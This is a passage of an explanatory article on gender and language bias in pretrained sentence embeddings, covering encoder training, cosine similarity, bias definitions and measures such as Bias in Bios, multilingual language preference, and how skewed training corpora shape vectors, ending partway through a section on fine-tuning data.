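# Gender and language bias in pretrained sentence embeddings: how it arises, how it is measured and whether it can be removed

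## What a sentence embedding is and how it is trained

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The text may be a single word, a sentence or several pages. The network is called an encoder or embedding model, and its vectors let a computer compare meanings by arithmetic. Search engines, recommendation systems, hiring tools and chatbots that look up documents all use sentence embeddings.

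Encoders learn from very large collections of text and pick up regularities, including some involving gender and language, that have nothing to do with what a user is looking for. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026), it is well documented that search models often score a document higher when its wording is male than when the same document has female or neutral wording. Multilingual search models tend to favour documents in the language of the query, even over more relevant ones in other languages, according to *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). How to measure such effects, and whether they can be removed, depends a good deal on how an encoder condenses a text into one vector and on what its training rewards.

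### From text to vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. At this point "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". The vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers built around an operation called attention. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. In models like BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, attention runs in both directions, so the final vector for "bank" depends on the whole sentence. In language models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

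The transformer returns one vector per token, and pooling turns these into one vector for the text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) writes pooling as a weighted sum, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector of token i and αᵢ is its weight. Mean pooling gives each of the n tokens the weight 1/n. CLS pooling puts all the weight on a special summary token, CLS, at the start of the text. Under causal attention, the first token can't draw on the text after it, so causal models usually use the last token instead. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end-of-sequence token to the text and uses its final vector as the embedding.

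The pooling method determines how a single word influences the embedding. Chen and colleagues took pairs of documents that differed in one gendered word and swapped the network's internal values between the two, position by position, to see which swaps changed the search score. In a CLS-pooled model, the gendered word's own position mattered less in the later layers and the CLS position mattered more, which suggests that attention carries the signal into the CLS token. In a mean-pooled model, the signal stayed at the word's position and entered the embedding through the average.

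*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current embedding model whose transformer has 24 layers and represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Mean pooling averages the token vectors into one, a matrix multiplication expands that vector to 768 numbers, and a final division scales it to length 1.

### Cosine similarity

The usual score for how alike two texts are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

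cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u · u. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Take a = (1, 2, 2), b = (2, 1, 2) and c = (2, −2, 1), each of length 3. Then a · b = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine of a and b is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a and c the dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Multiplying b by ten would not change its direction or its cosine with a.

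*Pretrained Models*, a documentation page for the Sentence Transformers software library, which runs embedding models, compares a query with several sentences. For a query about which planet is known as the Red Planet, the model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B gives a cosine similarity of 0.61 to a sentence about the iron in Mars's soil, 0.44 to one about Jupiter and 0.19 to one about photosynthesis.

### Pretraining and contrastive fine-tuning

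Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the transformer learns to predict words in a huge, mostly English corpus. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, while generative language models learn to predict the next word. Developers rarely pretrain a model just for embeddings and usually start from an existing language model instead. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes starting from Google's Gemini as the "pre-training" of its encoder.

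Pretraining alone yields poor sentence embeddings. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the cosine scores of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. Mean-pooled BERT vectors reached an average rank correlation of 54.8 (out of 100), and the CLS vector reached only 29.2. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 61.3. Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. This took less than 20 minutes and raised the score to 74.9.

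Most encoders since then use a contrastive loss for this second stage. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. In a batch of B pairs (qᵢ, pᵢ), the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(qᵢ, pᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)/τ) ]

where j runs over all the passages in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the right passage. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a question has a cosine of 0.8 with its own passage, 0.3 with a second and 0.1 with a third. The right passage gets 99% of the total and the loss is about 0.008. If the second passage had a cosine of 0.7, the share would fall to 73% and the loss would rise to 0.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, so it pulls partners together and pushes the other passages away, above all those that lie too close.

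Developers extend this basic form by adding a "hard negative" to many training examples. This is a passage that resembles the right answer but is wrong, and it is included in the sum in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues also drop any supposed negative whose similarity exceeds that of the true pair by more than 0.1, because it is probably an unlabelled correct answer.

This loss depends only on the similarities and on which texts are paired, so encoding any feature that helps identify a text's partner lowers it. If French questions are usually paired with French passages, encoding the language lowers the loss. Encoding gender does too when paired texts tend to refer to people of the same gender.

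Sentence Transformers trained its general-purpose models on more than a billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs and later kept about 12 million high-quality ones, selected by a cosine above 0.7. Small models are often also trained by distillation, which moves their vector for a text towards the one a larger embedding model gives it. For roughly 2.3 trillion of its 2.9 trillion training tokens, EmbeddingGemma 2 learned almost entirely by distillation from Gemini Embedding 2, and the contrastive loss took over for the rest. Distillation would probably also pass on any skew in the larger model's vectors, at least until the contrastive stage reshapes the smaller model's vectors.

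### Retrieval and classification

Dense retrieval is search by embedding. The system encodes every document once and stores the vectors in an index. It then encodes each query and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest, usually by cosine. Large collections use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds almost all of the closest vectors without comparing the query with every one. Comparing embeddings is much faster than running a network on each pair of texts. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes BERT about 65 hours when it processes every pair, compared with about 5 seconds using separate embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system gives the top few documents to a language model, which writes its answer from them. A document just below the cutoff never reaches the language model, so small differences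 in similarity can change which documents the answer draws on.

Embeddings also serve as the input to classifiers, for instance one that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The standard choice is logistic regression, which learns one weight per number in the vector and outputs the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w · x + b))), where w holds the weights, x is the embedding and b is a constant. Training the classifier leaves the encoder unchanged. Such a classifier can need very little of the vector, though retrieval suffers more when numbers are removed. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first 2 of the 3,584 numbers that the model gte-Qwen2 produces, and the average score on five classification tasks was 76.3. The older E5-large scored 75.7 with all 1,024 of its numbers. The pattern was much the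 same when the numbers were picked at random, so the same information must be repeated across many coordinates, and deleting a few would not remove it.

### Directions and subspaces

A direction in the embedding space is a vector d of length 1, and the dot product x · d measures how far an embedding x extends along it. A property of texts often corresponds roughly to a direction. Researchers commonly find this direction by taking pairs of texts that differ in a single respect, subtracting one embedding from the other and averaging the differences. Jang and colleagues did this with 533,000 passages and their machine translations to get one average offset per language. Chen and colleagues similarly averaged differences between male and female wordings, using values from inside the network.

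Removing a direction d from an embedding x means subtracting the part of x that lies along d, which gives x′ = x − (x · d)d. With x = (1, 2, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 2.2 and x′ is (−0.32, 0.24, 2), which has a dot product of 0 with d. The subtraction changes every coordinate where d is nonzero. A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. For example, two different directions span a plane. Removing a subspace means repeating the subtraction for each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

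### Anisotropy

Embeddings often lie within a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. If they pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random texts would be 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in the word vectors inside three language models. In GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last.

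Embeddings of whole texts show the same pattern. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, with one of the 768 coordinates holding 41% of the variance. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports averages of 0.93 to 0.97 for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT without contrastive training, and 0.28 to 0.50 for a Sentence-BERT model on the same texts. These texts all come from one narrow domain, so some of the similarity is presumably real.

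Contrastive training usually spreads the vectors out, because it pushes unrelated texts apart. EmbeddingGemma 2 has an extra loss term to spread them, which penalises the squared dot product between the vectors of different texts in a batch. But the training method only roughly predicts how spread out the vectors will be. Among Parupudi's nineteen encoders, E5-Mistral's vectors were crowded together despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT's were well spread without it. When Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder's vectors, the average correlation between cosine scores and the correct labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on the nine crowded encoders. It fell slightly on the other ten, because their top directions carried meaning.

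The same raw cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. In another example from Sentence Transformers, instructor-large assigns a question about yam plants a cosine of 0.88 with a passage on yams and 0.70 with a passage on housing law. The irrelevant housing passage thus scores higher than the correct answer about Mars did with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (0.61). A gap of 0.05 between texts about men and texts about women is therefore large in one model and small in another, so comparisons between models have to account for the spread of each model's scores.

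### From word vectors to the models of 2026

The first widely used embeddings were word vectors such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Researchers derived them by predicting or counting which words occur near each other. Each word had one vector, whatever its context. In 2018, ELMo and BERT brought vectors that depend on the sentence. In 2019, Sentence-BERT made them usable for comparing whole texts. The E5 and BGE series then applied contrastive training to BERT-type models at a much larger scale.

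Developers then began adapting generative language models, which are larger and have learned from more text. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. E5-Mistral keeps causal attention and uses the end token's output as the embedding, while GritLM switches to attention in both directions and averages the outputs of all the tokens. Qwen3 Embedding still follows E5-Mistral's design, and Google's two 2026 models follow GritLM's. The table lists four recent models adapted from language models, with their average scores on the multilingual version of MTEB, the standard benchmark for embeddings. The figures for Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) come from its model card.

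| Model | Date | Adapted from | Parameters used for text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | June 2025 | Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70.6 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | February 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | 677 million | 67.7 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | May 2026 | Gemini | – | 69.9 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | October 2026 | Gemma 4 | 271 million | 61.4 |

BERT-type encoders remain in use beside them. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), a July article on how small a multilingual search model can be, lists BGE-M3 and gte-multilingual-base among the existing options with 100 million to 600 million parameters. The older and smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder of 22.7 million parameters from the Sentence Transformers project, was the most downloaded model of any kind on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026, with 142 million downloads according to Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models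 on hugging face* (2026). Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users, but it is still a reason to consider bias results on small BERT-type models relevant today.

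## What counts as bias in an embedding

Researchers use the word "bias" for several properties of an embedding, and a model can have one without the others. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out in *Choose Your Lenses* that each way of measuring gender bias amounts to a different definition of it, which makes studies hard to compare.

### Gender

For gender, four properties matter:

- Association bias: texts about an occupation or trait lie closer to texts about one gender than to texts about the other.
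- Gender information: whatever in an embedding lets a classifier predict the gender of the person a text is about.
- Retrieval preference: a search system tends to score documents of one gender higher when their relevance is equal.
- Outcome disparity: the decisions of a system built on the embeddings differ between groups.

Measures of association bias and gender information are intrinsic, meaning that they are calculated from the vectors alone, while measures of retrieval preference and outcome disparity are extrinsic, meaning that they are calculated from the results of a task.

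Embeddings can contain gender information without having association bias. For example, a made-up encoder could represent each text with three numbers. The first stands for nursing, the second for engineering and the third for gender, positive for women and negative for men. "Engineer" gets the vector (0, 1, 0), a female engineer's biography gets (0, 1, 1) and a male engineer's gets (0, 1, −1). A classifier can read each person's gender from the third number. But "engineer" has a cosine of 0.71 with both biographies, so there is no association bias, and a recruiter's search for "engineer" ranks them equally.

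If "engineer" moves to (0, 1, −0.3), its cosine with the man's biography rises to 0.88 and its cosine with the woman's falls to 0.47. The encoder now has an association bias, and the search has a retrieval preference for the man's biography. If the recruiter's software then deletes names and pronouns before encoding, both biographies become (0, 1, 0). They no longer contain gender information and the search is tied again, but the encoder still places "engineer" closer to texts about men.

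Retrieval preference doesn't always cause an outcome disparity. If the recruiter interviews both engineers, their order makes no difference. An outcome disparity can also arise without association bias. For example, a company might use the original vectors to train a classifier to recognise engineers, with examples in which nearly all the engineers are men and most of the other people are women. The classifier would probably learn a negative weight for the third number and miss some female engineers, even though the encoder placed "engineer" exactly halfway between the genders.

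Search models sometimes score one wording higher for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In some of the largest score gaps that Chen and colleagues found, the gender-neutral document shared a word with the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" But current embedding models also show association bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports stereotyped associations in Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, based on 20 job postings with "agentic" wording (e.g. independence and ambition) and 20 with "communal" wording (e.g. care and cooperation).

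### Bias in Bios

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely used test of outcome disparity in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each opened with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The researchers removed that sentence, labelled each person as male or female from the pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography.

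Their measure is the true positive rate gap. For gender g and occupation y, the true positive rate is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier recognises:

TPR(g, y) = P(predicted occupation is y | gender is g, true occupation is y)

Gap(y) = TPR(female, y) − TPR(male, y)

In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would recognise about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised.

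The gaps followed the existing gender imbalance of the occupations: in each one, the gender in the minority did worse. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.85 for a classifier that used lists of the words present, 0.86 for averaged word vectors and 0.82 for a recurrent neural network. All three methods are older than today's sentence encoders, though averaging word vectors is a simple kind of sentence embedding.

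De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlations remained at 0.71 to 0.74. Classifiers could still predict gender from the remaining text, with 65.5% and 68.2% accuracy in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing would be right half the time.

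A true positive rate gap can arise only if the biographies contain gender information. If the biographies of male and female surgeons had the same mix of contents, any classifier would recognise the same share of each. But a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap. For example, the recurrent network put some weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it had little or no gap.

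### Language

Language bias also covers several things:

- Preference for English: English documents rank above equally relevant documents in other languages, whatever the language of the query.
- Same-language preference: documents in the language of the query rank above equally or more relevant documents in other languages.
- Lower quality for languages with little training text: the embeddings capture the meaning of texts in those languages less well.

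A preference for English and a preference for the query's language can be told apart only when the query is not in English, because with an English query both favour the same documents. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found both patterns in multilingual rerankers, which are models that re-order the documents a search has found. With one of them, BGE-Reranker, about 60% of the documents were in English or the query's language. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports that retrievers also generally favoured the query's language, but that English documents often did even better.

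An encoder can perform poorly in a language without preferring some languages over others. If it represents Swahili poorly, it will search an all-Swahili collection badly, even though the collection contains no other language to prefer. An encoder could also work equally well within every language and still rank irrelevant French passages above relevant German ones for a French query.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) measured embedding quality in more than 275 languages. It gave encoders a sentence in another language, its English translation and a slightly altered version of that translation, for example with "doesn't believe" in place of "believes". An encoder passed if it placed the correct translation closer to the original sentence. Average scores rose with the amount of text per language in CC-100, a large web collection used for pretraining, with rank correlations of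 0.77 and 0.73 on two datasets. But the amount of text doesn't explain all the differences between languages. In the evaluation of *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025), languages with little training data averaged 72.2 and those with the most averaged 70.6. Arabic (65.2) and Korean (67.5) did especially badly, which the paper attributes to their distance from English.

Fair treatment of languages also has competing definitions. Yang, Jänich and colleagues (2024), in *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval*, propose that equally relevant documents should have the same expected rank whatever their language. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) instead examines whether the same query produces consistent rankings when written in different languages. A search engine that always put English documents first could pass this test and still violate Yang and colleagues' rule.

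### Hard cases

A search for "ovarian cancer" should rank documents about women highly. Chen and colleagues consider this appropriate and don't count it as a retrieval preference, because the documents differ in relevance. The encoder presumably also places "ovarian cancer" closer to texts about women, which geometrically resembles association bias but reflects what the words mean. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) makes a similar distinction for word vectors, separating gender-appropriate pairs such as "queen" and "king" from pairs that crowd workers judged to be stereotypes. Cosine similarity alone can't make this distinction, so someone has to decide which associations are acceptable.

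Chen and colleagues hold that changing a document's wording from male to female or neutral should not change its rank for the query "how to become CEO". This applies only when the documents are otherwise identical. An article about the obstacles women face in becoming chief executives has different content, and some searchers will find it more useful than a general guide.

If the embedding of a biography reflects the pronoun "she", it contains gender information, but it also represents the text correctly, and someone looking for biographies of women scientists needs that information. It becomes a problem when it affects a decision in which gender should not count, such as predicting a person's occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their test biographies and swapped the other gender indicators, so that "she" became "he" and vice versa. The predicted occupation changed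 for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the classifier.

A reader who wants results in her own language is a harder case, because the same ranking can help her and harm someone else. If she reads only Portuguese, an English document is of little use to her, however well it matches the topic. Yang and colleagues describe two other users, one who wants a single answer in any language and one who wants to see how coverage varies between languages. Same-language preference can hide the best answer from the first and give the second a distorted view of coverage. A language filter would serve the Portuguese reader more reliably than a preference built into the vectors, and other users could turn it off.

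### Is an accurate record biased?

Many associations are true, which is one argument against calling them bias. Most nurses are women, so an embedding that places "nurse" closer to women reflects a fact. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) calls such associations "veridical". In GloVe word vectors, it found a correlation of 0.90 between the female association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. For names that both men and women use, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who are women was 0.84. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a weaker correlation, 0.57, with British employment figures.

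*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) provides perhaps the best support for this view. It found that the share of women in an occupation explained 46% of the variation in the gender association of the occupation's word vector, and that occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had no measurable gender association. Vectors trained on text from each decade between 1910 and 1990 also tracked women's entry into the workforce. Removing these associations would destroy evidence that historians could use.

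The pattern extends beyond jobs, though less consistently. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) trained separate word vectors on tweets from 99 countries. The gender association of government words explained 28% of the variation between countries in women's political empowerment. Many other pairings of word groups with national statistics showed almost no relationship.

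Embeddings also reflect people's beliefs about gender, and Garg and colleagues found that their vectors matched stereotypes more closely than they matched the workforce. Ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women explained 66% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 41% for actual employment in the same analysis. When they put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant.

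International comparisons also count against the idea that embeddings simply record how men and women differ. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) studied word vectors from more than 70 countries and found stronger associations of men with careers, maths and science in richer and more individualistic countries. The associations also tended to be stronger in countries with more gender equality, but this correlation was weaker. However, men and women in richer countries also differ more in some respects, including choice of occupation, and the vectors may partly record those differences.

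Some gender associations don't correspond to any obvious fact about the world. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, examined about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, from static word vectors to frontier language models. Abstract terms leaned male in all 12, with an average correlation of −0.17 between male association and concreteness. The pattern remained after they removed words for people. "Justify" and "vindicate" lean male, while "whisper" and "singing" lean female. No employment statistic could make these associations accurate. The pattern may still reflect who appears online, since 67% of the faces in the images they collected were male.

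An accurate record can still lead to unfair decisions. The share of women among surgeons is a poor reason to overlook a particular woman whose biography describes years of surgery. In Bias in Bios, women made up 14.6% of the pool but only 11.6% of the classifier's selection, so its output was no longer accurate about the group either. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority shrank further. They connect this to compounding injustice, the idea that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that build on earlier injustices and make them worse. If past discrimination helped create an imbalance, the accuracy of the statistic does not justify decisions based on it.

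### Who is harmed, and how

Calling something a bias implies that it is wrong, but researchers often don't say why. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. The motivation was vague or missing in 16% of the papers, and even papers with a clear motivation often failed to explain who is harmed and how.

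Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, shows it in a worse light or ignores it. Thirty of the papers they reviewed cited allocational harms as motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite hypothetical effects, such as on CV screening, without measuring them. Blodgett and colleagues advise researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom, and to treat representational harms as serious in themselves.

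The true positive rate gap of a CV filter meets that standard fairly well, since it shows that the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. The consequences are much less clear, as Orgad and Belinkov argue, when the only finding is that male names lie closer to career words. A retrieval preference may harm the people described in the documents, who become harder to find, or searchers, who miss useful results.

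Nearly all these measures also leave out people who are neither men nor women. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels erase people who don't fit them, and a gap between two rates can't include a third group. The neutral documents that Chen and colleagues use don't represent non-binary people either, because replacing "husband" with "partner" removes the mention of gender without describing a non-binary person. Binary labels can mislead even in the apparently easy case of ovarian cancer, because some trans men have ovaries, and a search engine that ranked every document with male wording lower would serve them badly. Orgad and Belinkov expect that including non-binary people will require new methods.

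## How skewed training text shapes the vectors

The text that encoders learn from mentions men more often than women, and it tends to mention men and women in different contexts. Each skew can affect the vectors, and correcting one does not correct the other. The mix of languages is also uneven, especially in the labelled examples that teach an encoder which texts are similar. Many of these examples exist only in English or in translations from English.

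### Men and women in training corpora

In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones in the One Billion Word Benchmark, the corpus used to train ELMo. Tan and Celis repeated the count in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), with a slightly longer list of pronouns and three more corpora. They also recorded how often the pronouns appeared in the same sentence as occupations that are mostly male or mostly female in US labour statistics. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their percentages, show how many of these occupation mentions were of mostly male occupations.

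| Corpus | Used to train | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Mostly male occupations, with male pronouns | Mostly male occupations, with female pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | ELMo | 5.4 million | 1.6 million | 69% | 48% |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 16.3 million | 4.8 million | 49% | 36% |
| BooksCorpus | BERT, GPT | 18.7 million | 13.5 million | 68% | 53% |
| WebText (sample) | GPT-2 | 299,000 | 95,500 | 68% | 47% |

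Male pronouns outnumber female ones by more than 3 to 1 in three of the corpora, but only by 1.4 to 1 in BooksCorpus, perhaps because fiction has more female characters. BERT's two training corpora together contain about 1.9 male pronouns for every female one.

More recent web text is also mostly about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, sampled English pages from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and matched the names in them to entries in the database Wikidata. Women made up about 21% of the people identified. This figure covers only people notable enough to have an entry, and such databases are skewed too. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women, according to a 2021 figure cited by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) in *How far can bias go?*.

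Developers filter web text before training, which can change the balance again. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the list of banned words used for the web corpus C4 removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A filter that keeps text resembling a collection of "high-quality" web pages removed far more sentences overall, and it removed a larger share of those naming Western men (45%) than of those naming Western women (33%).

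Thaler and colleagues examined Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus used to train the open language model OLMo. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

### Frequency and context

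These statistics mix imbalances of frequency and context. A corpus can mention women less often than men overall, and it can mention women and men in connection with different activities.

In Zhao and colleagues' counts, even stereotypically female occupations such as nurse appeared more often with male pronouns (81,000 times) than with female ones (36,000), because the corpus has many more male pronouns. A larger share of the female pronouns appeared with these occupations (just over 2%, compared with about 1.5% of the male ones). Stereotypically male occupations appeared 170,000 times with male pronouns and 33,000 times with female ones.

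A developer could balance the number of male and female pronouns by including about 3.3 copies of every sentence with a female pronoun. The share of pronouns that are male would then fall from 84% to 61% near stereotypically male occupations, and from 69% to 40% near stereotypically female ones. This removes the general tilt towards men but leaves the stereotype in place, because the two groups of occupations are still about as far apart as before. Adding a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, known as counterfactual data augmentation, would correct both the tilt and the stereotype, because men and women would then appear in the same contexts.

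Real corpora show the same separation. BooksCorpus is far closer to gender parity than WebText, but in both, male pronouns appear with a clearly higher proportion of mostly male occupations than female pronouns do. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a sharper example in the roughly 2.1 million instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3. Female words were 7.7% more frequent than male ones, but most of the 15 occupations they studied still appeared mainly with men.

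Neither statistic predicted the fine-tuned model's behavior. When Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unspecified gender, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after this fine-tuning as before. They judged the surplus of female words too small to explain the change, and the occupation data suggested a change in the opposite direction. OLMo 3 generates text rather than embeddings, but the result suggests that counts of a model's training data are not a reliable guide to its bias.

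### From co-occurrence to vectors

GloVe offers the simplest view of how word counts become geometry. It first counts Xᵢⱼ, the number of times word j appears near word i, with some weighting. Each word i gets a vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and each context word j gets a vector uⱼ and a constant cⱼ. Training adjusts them all so that

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

If two words appear with the same neighbours in the same proportions, their vectors have to produce the same pattern of dot products, so they end up similar. The two words don't need to appear together. "Engineer" can move towards "he" because both often occur near words like "machine" or "football".

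Subtracting the formula for "he" from the formula for "she" gives

(w_she − w_he) · uⱼ ≈ log(X_she,j / X_he,j) − (b_she − b_he)

The left side measures how far context word j extends along a gender direction. The last term on the right is the same for every j, so context words differ along this direction only because of the ratio of their counts with "she" and "he". We can illustrate this roughly by treating each of Zhao and colleagues' two groups of occupations as a single word, and the female and male pronouns as "she" and "he". The logarithm of the ratio is −1.64 for the stereotypically male group and −0.81 for the stereotypically female group, so the two differ by 0.83 along the gender direction.

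Multiplying all the counts for "she" by 3.3 adds 1.2 to both logarithms. The constant b_she can absorb this, and the difference of 0.83 remains. To a first approximation, GloVe's gender associations therefore depend on context and not on overall frequency. Frequency still matters somewhat, because GloVe gives less weight to rare combinations and has less evidence about rare words.

Models like BERT get a similar result by predicting words. To fill the gap in "The nurse said that ___ was tired", BERT takes the dot product of its final vector at the gap with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. If "she" is the usual answer in the training text, moving the gap's vector towards the output vector for "she" lowers the loss. The gap's vector depends on "nurse" through attention, so the network learns to associate "nurse" with female gender.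 BERT may then also encode this association when it processes a complete sentence about a nurse, and pooling can carry it into the sentence embedding.

Zhao and colleagues found signals of this kind in ELMo, which also learns by predicting words. They took 400 sentences with gendered words, swapped the genders and compared the vectors of the occupation words in the two versions. They found one main direction that separated male contexts from female contexts, and another that separated occupations such as lawyer and developer from ones such as nurse and cashier. The first correctly reflects the gender in the sentence, while the second looks like association bias.

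In another test, a classifier predicted from an occupation word's vector whether the person was male or female. It was right for 95% of the men and 81% of the women, even though the researchers had balanced its examples. A plausible explanation is that ELMo's training text contained fewer female pronouns than male ones, but Zhao and colleagues did not retrain ELMo on a balanced corpus, so this remains a guess. The classifier also had only a few hundred original examples.

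### Removing documents and retraining

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from changing the training text and training again. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues did this with GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and on Simple English Wikipedia. Their main score measured, in standard deviations, how much more strongly science words leaned towards male words than arts words did. The *Times* vectors scored 1.14.

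Retraining without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so the researchers subtracted the word counts of one article at a time from the total and used a formula to estimate how the vectors in the score would change. They then ranked the articles from those that raised the score most to those that lowered it most. To check the estimates, they removed groups of articles, retrained the vectors several times and measured the actual changes. These closely matched the estimates, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup.

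Removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the score. The effect depended on which articles were removed. Across all the experiments, 38 of 40 targeted removals changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random ones. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the total, also lowered the score of vectors trained with a different method, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. Performance on a standard analogy test did not noticeably change in either case.

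Most of the 50 most influential articles made intuitive sense. Obituaries of male scientists raised the score, and an article about the glass ceiling in astronomy lowered it. Some of the 50 used only synonyms of the test's science and arts words, so a search for sentences that pair "he" with "physics" would have missed them.

However, the score is easy to reverse partly because of a weakness in the score itself. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way. Brunet and colleagues showed that particular documents cause a particular measured bias in word vectors. This does not mean that deleting 0.07% of a corpus would remove gender bias in general, or that the same method would work for a transformer.

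### Stereotypes in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can add associations or weaken existing ones. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), part of the training data for Sentence-BERT, contains about 570,000 labelled pairs of English sentences written by people. If the writers tend to refer to a nurse of unstated gender as "a woman", an encoder can learn to associate nurses with women.

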